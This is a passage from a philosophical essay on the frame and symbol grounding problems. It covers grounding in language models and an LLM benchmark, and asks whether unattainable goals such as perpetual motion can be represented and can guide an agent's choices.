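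Van Brakel suggested that the frame problem is a special case of the problem of complete description. The idea has some appeal, since an agent that wants to know everything its action leaves unchanged would seem to need a description of everything. Hayes and Ford titled their reply *Effective Descriptions Need Not Be Complete*. Reiter's solution to the logical frame problem partly supports both views. His axioms can omit most of what is true of the world, but for each fact they mention, they must include every way an action could change it.

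James Fetzer thought the frame problem was a case of the problem of induction. His 2005 encyclopedia article *Frame Problem* builds on a remark of Bertrand Russell's. It is false that the future will be like the past in every respect, and trivial that it will be like the past in some respect. An agent needs to know in which respects the future will be like the past, and Fetzer thought only laws of nature could settle this. One of his examples is the law that a match of a certain chemical composition will light when struck if it is dry and there is oxygen around it.

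Such a law supports a prediction only if it includes every property that affects the outcome. Fetzer calls a system closed when its description meets this requirement, and concludes that the frame problem is solvable in principle for closed systems with finitely many relevant properties. But this solution requires a complete list of the relevant properties from the start, and an agent with a relevance problem doesn't have one.

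Hayes objected that the frame problem is about finding good ways to express inferences, not about justifying them. According to Fetzer, though, Hayes conceded that a solution needs a theory of causation. Fetzer admits that an agent that knew the laws would still have a problem of representation. It would also still have the problem of attention, which Dennett illustrated with his robot that knows every probability. A robot can know the law about matches and not think of it when it strikes a match near a gas leak.

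Hayes and Ford describe the grounding problem as the problem of attaching formal symbols to the actual world. Harnad replies that this isn't quite right, because the words in a book already attach to the world very well as long as people read them. He wants to explain how symbols could be about the world when nobody is reading them.

### Grounding without relevance, and relevance without grounding

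If the frame problem is only a symptom of missing grounding, a grounded robot shouldn't have it. Suppose Dennett's first robot, R1, can recognize bombs, wagons and batteries by sight and touch as well as a person can. Then its symbol for "bomb" is about bombs. But R1 already knew where the bomb was and failed to take that into account, and being able to recognize bombs wouldn't have changed this.

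Grounding would still help R1 in one way. An agent with senses doesn't have to work out everything in advance, because it can look. If R1 glanced back while pulling the wagon, it would see the bomb on it and might have time to push the bomb off. Harnad makes a similar point when he recommends letting the real world affect a robot directly instead of simulating that world inside it. But R1 can't look at the results of an action it hasn't yet taken, and it can't look at everything around it, so it would have to know that glancing back was worthwhile.

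People are grounded if anything is, yet they too overlook things that matter. Chow (2013) argues that humans solve the frame problem on one interpretation of it but not on another. When people do find what is relevant, something other than grounding may be responsible. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* develops the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's proposal that emotions are nature's solution, because they quickly direct attention to the features of a situation that matter. A frightened robot might have thought of the bomb first. Fear does depend on recognizing dangerous things, but a robot could recognize a bomb and feel nothing about it.

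Harnad could reply that R1 isn't grounded in the sense he cares about. He wants a robot that can do everything a person can do, and such a robot would have no more trouble with relevance than a person has. But if "grounded" means having passed the Total Turing Test, this is true by definition, because a robot that had more trouble would fail the test. It doesn't show that contact with the world enables the robot to find what is relevant.

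Harnad's diagnosis also implies that an ungrounded system can't escape the frame problem. A chess program is a fairly clear counterexample. Its symbol for a knight isn't connected to real knights, horses or physical chess pieces. Yet the program records exactly what each move changes and leaves unchanged, and it picks out the few continuations that matter from an enormous number. Harnad accepts that formal systems do very well with formal objects, so he could restrict his claim to systems that deal with the real world.

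But Reiter's axioms can describe real guns and real chairs, and they solve the logical problem without being grounded. Harnad's best reply, and a fair one, is that the system relies on its author's contact with the world. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will make some mistakes about what affects what unless it can learn this from the kitchen itself. Grounding therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for solving part of the frame problem in a new environment, and it may not be necessary in a familiar one.

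### What would count as a solution?

People also disagree about what would count as solving the grounding problem. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi set the strictest test, which they call zero semantic commitment. An artificial agent may have capacities of its own, but nobody may build meanings into it, and nobody who already understands meanings may supply them from outside. Otherwise, they think, the designer has assumed what the solution was supposed to explain.

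Their own proposal is a simple machine whose sensor controls its motors so that it follows a wall. A second part of the machine attaches symbols to the internal states that go with its actions. For example, the state the machine is in while it turns left could give a symbol its first, primitive meaning. They insist that the purpose of the action has no direct influence on this meaning, since a purpose would bring in a standard from outside.

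Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that no solution can pass this test, including Taddeo and Floridi's. He asks how the machine's behaviour differs from that of a sunflower, which turns towards the sun but, as Floridi agrees, has no meanings. If the machine is trying to do something, it can succeed or fail, and it can use a symbol rightly or wrongly. But then it has a goal, and Taddeo and Floridi reject rival systems for having a built-in marker of success. If the machine has no goal, nothing it does is better or worse than anything else, and there is no reason to call its states meanings.

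Luc Steels, by contrast, announced in a 2008 paper that the symbol grounding problem had been solved by physical robots that act without human intervention once an experiment begins. In his language games, one robot names an object in view and another has to identify it. When they fail, they adjust their words and categories, and after many rounds they share a vocabulary that nobody wrote for them.

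Müller accepts that the robots reproduce part of what language does, but points out that the programmers decided what counts as successful communication and chose settings under which the robots achieve it. He also thinks Steels has changed the question. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding them, and asked how there could be any understanding in such a system. Müller says that building robots that name objects correctly doesn't answer this question, just as modelling lactation doesn't produce milk.

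Müller therefore divides the problem in two. The hard problem is how physical processes give rise to meaning. He thinks this includes the problem of consciousness, since part of understanding something is the experience of understanding it. The hard problem may also not be well formed. The easy problem is how to explain and reproduce what meaning does in artificial agents. Müller recommends working on the easy problem and leaving it to cognitive science.

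Müller's most important claim for the argument about unattainable goals is that an agent needs goals before its symbols can have meaning. Meaning requires that some uses of a symbol be right and others wrong, and he sees no source for this in an agent that isn't trying to do anything. But goals don't require symbols, since Müller thinks plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having symbols. His account also fits Harnad's forager, whose goal of staying fed and healthy makes eating a toadstool a mistake.

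If Müller is right, the first premise of the argument is false as a general claim, because a plant's goals would guide its growth without any representation of them. On his view, the agent's earliest goals aren't symbols, so they don't need grounding. This also removes the threat of circularity in Nunes and Antunes's definition, on which goals guide the grounding of symbols.

The forager never finishes the task of staying alive, but she still learns from each mushroom whether she chose well. A machine whose only goal was perpetual motion would get no such feedback from its mistakes.

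A defender of the first premise could restrict it to goals that an agent can state and reason about, such as complete knowledge. Müller gives no reason to think a plant could have such a goal.

### Liu's proofs

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to prove that no fixed algorithm can carry out grounding. Liu starts from a set G of symbols that are grounded directly. The closure C(s) of a symbol s contains s, the symbols that define it, the symbols that define those, and so on. The definition of grounding is then

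s is groundable if and only if C(s) ∩ G ≠ ∅.

If G contains "horse" and the definition of "zebra" uses "striped" and "horse", then "zebra" is groundable. This requirement is weak because one grounded symbol in the closure is enough, so "zebra" would be groundable even if nothing grounded "striped".

Liu assumes that the system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. Gödel's methods then allow it to construct a sentence P that amounts to "G cannot ground this sentence". In symbols, the system proves

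P ↔ ¬Groundable(P).

If P is groundable, the system can prove that P is false, which Liu says contradicts the system's consistency. So P must be ungroundable, which makes it true, and the system has proved a sentence that its experience can't ground. Liu concludes that no finite set of grounded symbols is enough.

But there is no contradiction in the first case. Under Liu's definition, a sentence is groundable if its words lead back to G, so a false sentence such as "Zebras have no stripes" can be groundable. P, the claim that P can't be grounded, may also be groundable and false. To rule this out, Liu would have to assume that every groundable sentence is true, which the definition doesn't require.

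A later theorem is supposed to show that no general rule inside the system could ground every sentence that needs it. Part of the proof is hard to dispute. The system can't deduce a new experience from what it already has, any more than a person can deduce what durian tastes like. The other part considers a rule that connects P to a symbol already in G. This makes P groundable, so P is no longer true. Liu calls this a contradiction, but P has only changed from true to false. If a robot proves that a door is closed and then opens it, it hasn't contradicted itself, because its proof was about the situation before it acted. Reiter's axioms keep track of situations for this reason. Liu's proof leaves situations out, and so wrongly treats the effect of an action as an inconsistency.

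In the final step, Liu adds a second program that decides when to ground new symbols. The two programs form one larger system, and Liu argues that fixed axioms and rules determine everything it will ever do, and that the earlier limit therefore applies to it too. But Liu overlooks the difference between a learning rule and its data. A neural network may use the same rule throughout its training, but what it becomes also depends on its data, and if the data come from a camera, no axiom inside the system determines them. Similarly, the forager could keep the same way of learning all her life and still learn new things from the mushrooms she finds.

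Most learning systems don't fit Liu's other assumptions either. A neural network isn't a set of axioms, and nobody expects all its outputs to be consistent. Even if the proofs were sound, they concern an unusual sentence about its own groundability. A robot that could never ground that sentence might still have no trouble grounding "bomb" or "paperclip".

### Language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much like someone trying to learn Chinese from a library written entirely in Chinese. They represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, rather than as symbols with definitions. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that this raises the grounding problem in a new form, the question of how these vectors could be about anything in the world. They call it the vector grounding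 problem.

Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and say that the one at issue is reference, or whether the model's internal states are about things. They say reference requires a suitable causal connection between the states and the things, and a history of selection that gives the states the function of carrying information about those things. The causal connection can run through the people who wrote the text. Selection can occur when developers train a model further on human judgments of its answers, as they often do. If people reward it for saying correctly that Paris is the capital of France, training may preserve an internal state because it carries information about France. They conclude that language models can refer to the world, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

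This solution would fail Taddeo and Floridi's test because the people who judge the answers already understand them. But children also learn to speak from adults who already understand the language, and if the test excludes children, it is probably too strict. A better objection is that people also reward answers that merely sound true. Training might then preserve an internal state because it helps the model produce answers the judges like, and it would be hard to say whether that state was about France or about the judges.

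This dispute makes it unclear whether language models are evidence against Harnad's diagnosis. They are if they can tell what is relevant without being grounded. But if Mollo and Millière are right that language models can be grounded, the models' success might even support the diagnosis.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure how well language models handle both problems. Oka tested 13 models, counting a compressed version of one of them separately. Each model got one prompt per problem, repeated five times, with no examples.

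In the frame problem task, the model acts as a city guide. The prompt lists ten facts about the city, including that children are playing in the square, trains are late, mimosa is in flower in a park, and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. The model has to say which facts matter for a visitor who wants to go to the library and suggest a route. It then has to revise the route because the path near the café is closed and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum. In the grounding task, the model reads about an unknown object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model has to make up a story about the kluben, say what inner traits would go with its warmth and elasticity if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth is related to its absorbing light.

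GPT-4o scored the answers on six criteria worth ten points each, so the maximum was 60. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Frame problem | Grounding problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi 3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

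Oka cautiously concludes that certain models are beginning to have a substantial ability to answer both problems. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the only judge was a language model that was also one of the models being tested, and Oka didn't compare its judgments with those of human experts. The judge may also have been inconsistent. It gave Phi 3 an average of 28 on the frame problem and the compressed version of Phi 3 only 19, although Oka describes their answers' content as superficially identical.

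The frame problem task also leaves out most of the frame problem. A model can label each of the ten facts as relevant or irrelevant, one at a time. Dennett's R2D1 failed with this method, but it works well with only ten facts because Oka has already done nearly all of the selecting. The prompt doesn't include a map, so the model can't work out a real route to the library, and the judge can only assess whether the answer sounds sensible.

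The kluben task has a similar problem. The prompt defines "kluben" in ordinary words, so the task tests whether a model can combine words the way Harnad's top layer combines "striped" and "horse". The grounding problem is whether "warm" is about warmth for the model, and no answer to these questions could settle that. Two of the six criteria were creativity and style, which may be why Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model that did badly on the city task, beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this one.

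The much stronger models released since then would probably score higher, but Harnad's warning about small amounts of data would apply to them too. A good answer about ten facts in an imaginary city is consistent with a model understanding what matters in a city, and also with many less generous interpretations.

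## Can an agent represent something that does not and cannot exist?

If "zebra" can connect to the world through "striped" and "horse", perhaps a goal that nothing fulfils can also connect to the world through familiar words. If so, the argument's fourth premise loses half of its support. But philosophers encountered the difficulty about goals before Harnad's work on symbols, when they tried to explain purpose without mentioning minds.

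### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted an account of purpose that would cover both animals and machines. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in both. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own in this sense, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement heads for no final condition.

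The torpedo works by negative feedback. At each moment there is an error,

e(t) = g(t) − x(t),

where g is the position of the target and x is the position of the torpedo, and the torpedo steers so as to reduce it. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior". This has the attraction that nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. The torpedo turns left now because of a sound that reaches it now.

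But they use "goal" in two senses. By their definition, the torpedo's goal is a condition, hitting the ship. They also use "goal" for the source of the signals, which is the ship itself, since the collision hasn't happened yet and sends no signals. This slip matters little while there is a ship, and the authors had been thinking about cases of that kind. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to track a real enemy aircraft and forecast where it would be by the time a shell arrived.

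### The missing goal-object

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that people seek things that do not exist. An explorer may spend years looking for the fountain of youth. She has a purpose, but she receives no signals from the fountain, because it does not exist. Israel Scheffler (1959) called this the problem of the missing goal-object.

One repair is to identify a creature's goal by what similar behaviour has achieved in the past. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) reports Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Other cats have caught mice after crouching like this, so perhaps this cat is trying to catch one. The repair doesn't help with the explorer, since nobody has ever found the fountain. If we drop the requirement of past success, we face what Scheffler calls the difficulty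 of multiple goals. The cat's crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream.

A better repair is to describe what the cat would have done. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it, and would have kept after it when it ran. Tugby gives counterexamples. Suppose the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as the mouse came out. Then the cat would not have chased the mouse, although it was waiting for one. And if a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone for it, although it was not waiting for cream. We could add that the cat must meet no obstacles, but then we have to say what an obstacle is. A complete list would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, we are left with the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

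This repair works less well for goals that are logically impossible. If the explorer found the fountain, she would presumably drink from it. But suppose an amateur mathematician is looking for the largest prime number, which provably doesn't exist. On the standard theory of such conditionals, any statement about what would happen if something logically impossible were the case is trivially true. So it is true that he would publish the number if he found it, and equally true that he would ignore it, which means we can't use these conditionals to show that he was looking for it. It is more informative to say that he would stop looking if he came to *believe* he had found it, but that mentions a belief, which is the kind of thing the feedback theory was supposed to avoid.

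Identifying goals by patterns of behaviour also attributes goals to things that have none. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and returns there whenever someone pushes it away. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble therefore shows both traditional signs of a goal, reaching one state by many routes and persisting despite disturbance. Bedau considers several conditions meant to exclude the marble, and finds that they let in slightly more complicated pendulums or exclude real goal-directed systems, such as the one that regulates water in the blood.

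### A goal inside the agent

A feedback system can operate without a goal-object, provided that something inside the system stands in for the goal. Suppose somebody sets the thermostat of a cold store to −300 °C, which is below absolute zero (about −273 °C) and so cannot be reached. The thermostat still works as usual, comparing the thermometer reading with the setting and keeping the cooler running because the room is warmer than the setting. The signals come from the room, and the setting, which stands in for the goal, is part of the device.

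The setting can also distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. If the cooler can only get the room down to −20 °C, it will run without stopping whether the setting is −300 °C or −200 °C, so an observer who watched only the cooler could not tell these goals apart. Similarly, what is happening in the cat's brain may determine whether it is waiting for a mouse or for cream.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel opposed a view of this kind because nobody can observe the inner program that supposedly fixes an organism's goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. That seems right, because the cat could have been waiting for something specific even if we never learn what it was.

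In people, the stand-in is a mental representation. On the usual account, which Garson describes in *Function and Teleology*, someone who exercises for the sake of her health is moved by her representation of her future health, together with her other beliefs and desires, rather than by the future health itself. The account was meant to avoid causes that come after their effects, but it also solves the problem of the missing goal-object. While a marathon runner is training, her finishing the race doesn't exist yet, and it never will if she breaks her ankle in the last week. Any goal that an agent has not yet reached is absent when the agent acts, and it can no more send signals than the fountain of youth can. If a representation can guide the runner, the fountain's absence alone is no reason why one couldn't guide the explorer.

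Tugby objects that simple goal-directed systems can hardly have inner representations in a literal sense. Weaker notions of representation might cover them. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that an evolved program guides goal-directed processes, for example when a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched. Garson suggests that this may amount to representation without a mind. If the stream dried up while the salmon was at sea, the salmon would still have the program that guides it there.

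Tugby prefers to explore the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of a system, like fragility. A glass can be fragile and never break, so a system could be directed at an outcome that never occurs. This works well for the cat. It is less clear what a disposition towards an outcome that *cannot* occur would be, and an account that relies on representations seems to work better there. Besides, people who seek impossible things can usually say what they are looking for.

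### Perpetual motion in familiar terms

A goal can affect an agent's behavior through a representation inside the agent, but the representation must be about that goal rather than another. Mollo and Millière require a causal connection between a representation and what it represents, and perpetual motion machines have never caused anything. If an agent's symbol for such a machine were a single mark with no parts and no definition, it is hard to see how the symbol could be about perpetual motion rather than about the largest prime, or about nothing.

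But the inventor's symbol does have parts. Harnad applies this reply to an extreme case, the "peekaboo unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without a trace whenever anybody turns their senses or instruments on it. Nobody could observe one, even in principle, but he still thinks the phrase is perfectly meaningful because we understand "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words that define it.

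Sensors and cameras can't help an agent represent such an animal, so the example shows how little the bottom of Harnad's three layers has to contribute. Nor could anyone learn about peekaboo unicorns from mistakes, as the forager learned about mushrooms. The meaning comes entirely from how the description combines words that people learned elsewhere, including words like "whenever" and "without", which don't name anything a person could point to. Harnad's theory explains much less about how those words get their meaning. The same gap affects ordinary goals, such as "leave the house without the dog".

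Perpetual motion is a better test than the unicorn because people have had it as a goal. Suppose an inventor wants a machine that runs a lamp for ever with no energy coming in. She knows what machines and lamps are, and she can measure energy. She can define "for ever" to mean that there is no later time at which the lamp goes out, even though nobody has experienced something lasting for ever.

She can also recognize each failure. One machine has a battery hidden in its base. Another has a heavy flywheel, and the lamp burns for most of an hour before it fades. She can even predict this. If a machine starts with a store of energy E₀, takes in none, and uses at least p watts, it must stop by the time

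t = E₀ / p.

A flywheel that stores 36,000 joules and feeds a 10-watt lamp must stop within an hour. A larger flywheel would last longer but would also stop. She can therefore use the specification to judge any machine she could build, and every one of them would fail it.

Her goal is about machines, lamps and energy, and how they would have to be related, even though there is no such machine. A goal therefore can't be identified with the set of situations that would fulfil it. If it could, looking for the largest prime and looking for a round square would be the same goal, because no situation contains either and both sets are empty. But the goals differ because their descriptions differ, and someone looking for the largest prime would study factors, while someone looking for a round square would study shapes.

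There is also a more direct reason to think people can represent perpetual motion. The inventor's critics believe that perpetual motion machines are impossible, and they must represent such machines to believe this. If the words "perpetual motion" had no connection to the world, "perpetual motion is impossible" would be meaningless, but it is true and took physicists a long time to establish. A defender of the fourth premise could reply that representing something in a belief is different from representing it as a goal. That may be true, but the difference would then lie in what the agent does with the representation, and the connection to the world would be the same in both cases.

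A goal's terms can also be ungrounded, as when somebody orders a robot to make a blick and the robot has no definition of "blick", no samples, and nobody to ask. If a blick is an ordinary spoon, the robot could make one in a minute, but it still couldn't tell whether a spoon, a chair or an empty table counts as a failure. The goal is attainable but has almost no connection to the world for the robot, unlike the inventor's goal, which is well connected but unattainable. The third premise is a reasonable demand to make of a goal, but being attainable is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting it.

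Grounded words must also combine into a condition that things could meet or fail to meet. The words in "a machine that is heavier than Tuesday" are all familiar, but they don't specify what a machine would have to be like to fit the description.

### Galatea and the windup toy

The robot could do better if it formed the goal of making whatever its owner means by "blick". The robot can understand that description without knowing what fits it. Villarreal describes this indirect kind of representation in *Galatea and the windup toy*.

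He distinguishes first-order signs, which stand for something directly, from higher-order signs, which stand for something by way of other signs. "Apple juice" begins as a higher-order sign for a child who knows about apples and about juice. Later it may become just the name of a drink, and she could go on using it correctly even if "apple" came to mean pine cones. Something that doesn't exist yet can't have a first-order sign, because there is nothing for the sign to stand for, so physicists can pick out the theory of quantum gravity only by its role. Villarreal adds that this higher-order sign works even though they can't know whether they will ever find the theory.

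This is close to Harnad's account of the zebra, and it counts against the fourth premise. If a description can direct a search before anyone knows whether something fits it, the search doesn't depend on that thing existing. There may be no theory that fills the role, but the physicists' goal would have had the same content either way.

Villarreal also claims that agents with fixed goals cannot seek anything new. He retells the myth of Pygmalion, whose statue came to life as the woman Galatea. In his version, Pygmalion is an inventor who builds a windup automaton with a response prepared for nearly every situation, and a goddess then makes a living copy of it, Galatea. The automaton tries to get rid of Galatea because she is in its way. To stop it, she has to invent a means of control that neither of them knows about. Villarreal says she can do this because she can take a higher-order sign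 as her goal. The automaton's goals are specific outcomes in the world as it already understands it, so it could never invent anything in return.

The story doesn't support such a general conclusion, because the toy not only has fixed goals but also can't learn or experiment. That second handicap is enough to explain why it loses. Suppose Pygmalion gives it a workshop, where it tries out devices at random and keeps any that slow Galatea down. It might well come up with a device nobody had thought of, without any change to its goal. An agent can find new means without wanting novelty for its own sake. Galatea would get nowhere with her higher-order goal if she couldn't generate and test ideas.

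A fixed goal can also be a higher-order description, such as "make something unlike anything made so far." An agent could keep this goal unchanged for a thousand years, even though each new invention would change what satisfies it. Villarreal cites a definition from Google DeepMind researchers, under which a system is open-ended if it produces artifacts that are both novel and learnable. An agent could adopt that definition as its final goal and never revise it.

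He is right on the narrower point that an agent that could represent only things it had already encountered could not have novelty or perpetual motion as a final goal. To aim at either, an agent has to be able to combine signs.

### Stating, recognising and simulating

"Modelling" a goal can mean at least three things. An agent may be able to state the goal, recognise that it has reached the goal, or simulate a world in which it has. The fourth premise is plausible mainly because it is easy to assume that what holds for simulating the goal also holds for stating and recognising it.

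Impossibility doesn't stop an agent from stating a goal, as the inventor's specification shows. Its effect on recognition is less obvious. She could never confirm that a lamp will burn *for ever*, however long she watched it. But that is because of the words "for ever", and she would have the same trouble if such lamps were possible. Suppose she wants a machine that, by the end of one day, has given out more energy than it had stored at the start and took in during the day:

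E_out > E₀ + E_in.

This is just as impossible, but she could recognise success in a day with some accurate meters. Her test still works, although nothing can pass it. The whole truth may instead be a goal that somebody could reach without being able to test whether they had.

Simulation is where impossibility makes a difference. If the inventor's world model includes the conservation of energy, and she uses it correctly, no series of actions she simulates will end with a working machine. She can get one only by changing the model or making a mistake in it. This happens easily enough. Take a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring, and simulate it by the simplest method, which calculates its position and speed at each step from their values at the step before. If h is the length of a step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates, the simulated energy grows at every step:

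Eₙ₊₁ = (1 + ω²h²) Eₙ.

With ω = 1 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the energy rises by 1% per step and reaches about 2.7 times its initial value after ten seconds. An agent that trusted this simulation would think it had found a source of free energy. A perpetual motion machine can therefore appear in a simulation, but only if the simulation is inaccurate.

A logically impossible goal is harder to simulate, because a model can't make it possible by leaving out a particular law. People can still reason about such a goal for a while. A mathematician who wants to find the largest prime can suppose that he has found it and call it N. If he multiplies together all the primes up to N and adds 1, none of those primes divides the result. The result must therefore have a prime factor larger than N, which contradicts the supposition. He learns that his goal is impossible by working out what would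 follow if he reached it.

Some attainable goals are also impossible to simulate in full. A physicist seeking the theory of quantum gravity can't simulate in complete detail a world in which she knows it, because she would need to have the theory already. She relies on a description of the theory's role and some tests for candidates. An inventor who wants perpetual motion can have the same kinds of description and tests. But an accurate model could, at least in principle, show the physicist succeeding, but not the inventor. If the inventor chooses what to do only by looking for a simulated future in which she succeeds, she will find none and will need another way to rank her options.

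## Can a goal that is never reached guide what an agent does?

If an inventor chooses only by looking for a simulated future in which her perpetual motion machine works, she has no reason to build one machine rather than another, or to build anything at all. Whether she can rank her options another way depends on what kind of goal she has and what she believes about it.

### When every policy is optimal

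*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, makes the idea of choosing by success exact. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, and the simplest goals are to reach certain states now, at the next step or eventually. Let P(ψ | π) be the probability that policy π achieves the goal ψ. An agent that follows π is competent at ψ if

P(ψ | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(ψ | π′),

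where the maximum is over all available policies π′, and δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the best possible robot would deliver a parcel 80% of the time, and δ is 0.25. A robot is then competent if it delivers the parcel at least 60% of the time.

If no policy can achieve ψ, every policy ties at zero, like the runner's plans for finishing a race before it starts. The inequality then becomes

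0 ≥ (1 − δ) · 0,

which is true for every policy and every value of δ. Setting δ to 0 normally allows only the best policies, but here it excludes nothing. The paper doesn't draw this consequence, which follows directly from its inequality. Its experiments use a related measure, the average of 1 − P(ψ | π) / max P(ψ | π′), and for an impossible goal this has no value at all, because it divides zero by zero.

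A standard that doesn't compare the agent with the best possible one gives the opposite result when the goal can't be reached. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a "good set" of states for ever. A thermostat's good set might be the states in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. If nothing could keep the room in that range, no thermostat is a good regulator, but every thermostat is optimal when compared with the best possible one, so neither standard distinguishes between thermostats.

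Richens and colleagues use their inequality to prove that an agent competent at enough goals must have a world model, and the proof shows what goes wrong when a goal is impossible. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this only from a robot's choices. She gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by opening the door at most k times in ten pulls or by opening it more than k times. The robot's first action shows which it has chosen. If k is 2, "more than 2" has a 62% chance of success and "at most 2" has a 38% chance. If k is 3, "more than 3" has only a 35% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 3, and the observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

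This works because one of the two alternatives always has at least an even chance, so the best available chance is never zero, and the proof explicitly relies on this. If both alternatives were impossible, the robot could choose either one, or do neither, and still count as optimal, so the observer would learn nothing about the lever.

An agent with an impossible final goal may still have a world model. The inventor may be very good at balancing wheels and measuring heat, and her competence at these goals could reveal what she knows about machines. But in the proof, her failure to achieve perpetual motion can't count as evidence for or against her having a world model.

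The paper's assumptions also exclude many goals that people would call impossible. Every state of the environment can be reached from every other, given enough time, so a world with a working perpetual motion machine isn't one of those states. A goal can still be impossible if it has to be reached too soon. A robot that is two rooms away from the kitchen can't be in the kitchen at the next step, so all its policies do equally well on that goal.

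### Two ways to break the tie

The zero in this derivation is the real chance of success, which the agent may not know. The paper also has a version of the inequality in which the probabilities come from the agent's own world model. Suppose the inventor gives a design with magnets a 0.02 chance of running for ever and a design with a flywheel a 0.01 chance. She is wrong about both. But if δ is 0.1, she must now choose a policy to which her model gives a chance of at least

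0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

The magnets pass and the flywheel fails. Her goal has ruled out a policy, although it is exactly as impossible as it was before.

If she lowered the two chances to two in a million and one in a million, the magnets would still pass and the flywheel would still fail. For an agent that wants nothing else, a goal with a tiny chance of success therefore guides its choices as much as a goal with a good chance, and stops guiding them only when the chance reaches zero. In practice, the guidance would probably fade earlier. Nobody has good evidence for the difference between one chance in a million and two, and an inventor who also wants to pay her rent will at some point find almost anything else a better use of her day.

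This way of breaking the tie works only if the agent mistakenly believes it can reach the goal, or is at least unsure whether it can. It is little help to a mathematician who wants to find the largest prime but has followed the proof that there isn't one.

The other way is to use a graded objective, which works even for an inventor who is certain that energy is conserved. Suppose one of her machines loses 3% of its energy on each turn and another loses 5%. If each starts with 100 joules, the first has about 74 joules left after ten turns and the second about 60. Neither is a perpetual motion machine, so both score zero on an achievement goal. But if her objective is to lose as little energy as possible, the first machine is better.

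An achievement goal is a graded objective with only two grades, so when no option can earn the higher grade, every option gets the lower one. With more grades, the inventor can compare options that all fall short, even when their results are uncertain. A third machine might lose 1% per turn if its bearing holds and 9% if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, its expected loss is 5%, so she should prefer the machine that reliably loses 3%.

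The objection that the inventor has simply changed her goal from perpetual motion to efficiency is partly right. The description "a machine that runs for ever" doesn't rank machines that stop, so she must get the ranking from somewhere else. If she wants only a prize reserved for perpetual motion, a machine that loses 3% of its energy is no better for her than one that loses 5%. But perpetual motion still gives her a quantity to measure, energy loss, and a best possible score, zero. Some impossible goals don't provide even that. The mathematician could look for bigger and bigger primes, but a bigger prime is no nearer to being the largest, because there are still infinitely many above it. The inventor can rank her machines without deciding whether a smaller energy loss brings her closer to perpetual motion in any useful sense.

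Suppose, though, that another day of polishing would always reduce the loss further, but never to zero. Then she could always finish a better machine by working longer. Her objective ranks all the machines she could finish, but none is the best.

### The wine that keeps getting better

The philosopher John Pollock described a problem of this kind in 1983. An immortal drinker owns a bottle of wine that improves every day, and she can drink it only once. To put numbers on it, let the value of opening the bottle on day n be

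V(n) = 1 − 1/n.

The wine is worth nothing on day 1, 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. On any day n, waiting until tomorrow would gain her

V(n + 1) − V(n) = 1/(n(n + 1)),

which is always more than zero. So every day she has a reason to wait, and if she always acts on it she never drinks the wine. That is as bad as drinking it on the first day and worse than drinking it on any other.

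She has no optimal policy, because each one that ends with a drink is worse than another. This differs from an impossible achievement goal, under which every policy is optimal because they all tie. Her goal lets her compare any two policies, but the rule "choose the best" doesn't select one. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could have the same problem. If it can double its number of factories each year by spending all its steel on factories, it will always do better to put off making paperclips for another year. If it always puts this off, it will never make one.

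She can solve part of the problem by satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking something good enough instead of looking for the best. If she will accept a shortfall of ε, she can open the bottle on the first day for which

1/n ≤ ε.

The shortfall falls to 0.01 on day 100. The inequality for competence can likewise use the unreachable value of 1 in place of the missing maximum. If δ is 0.01, opening the bottle on day 100 or any later day is competent, but never opening it isn't. If δ is 0, no choice is competent, because none reaches a value of 1.

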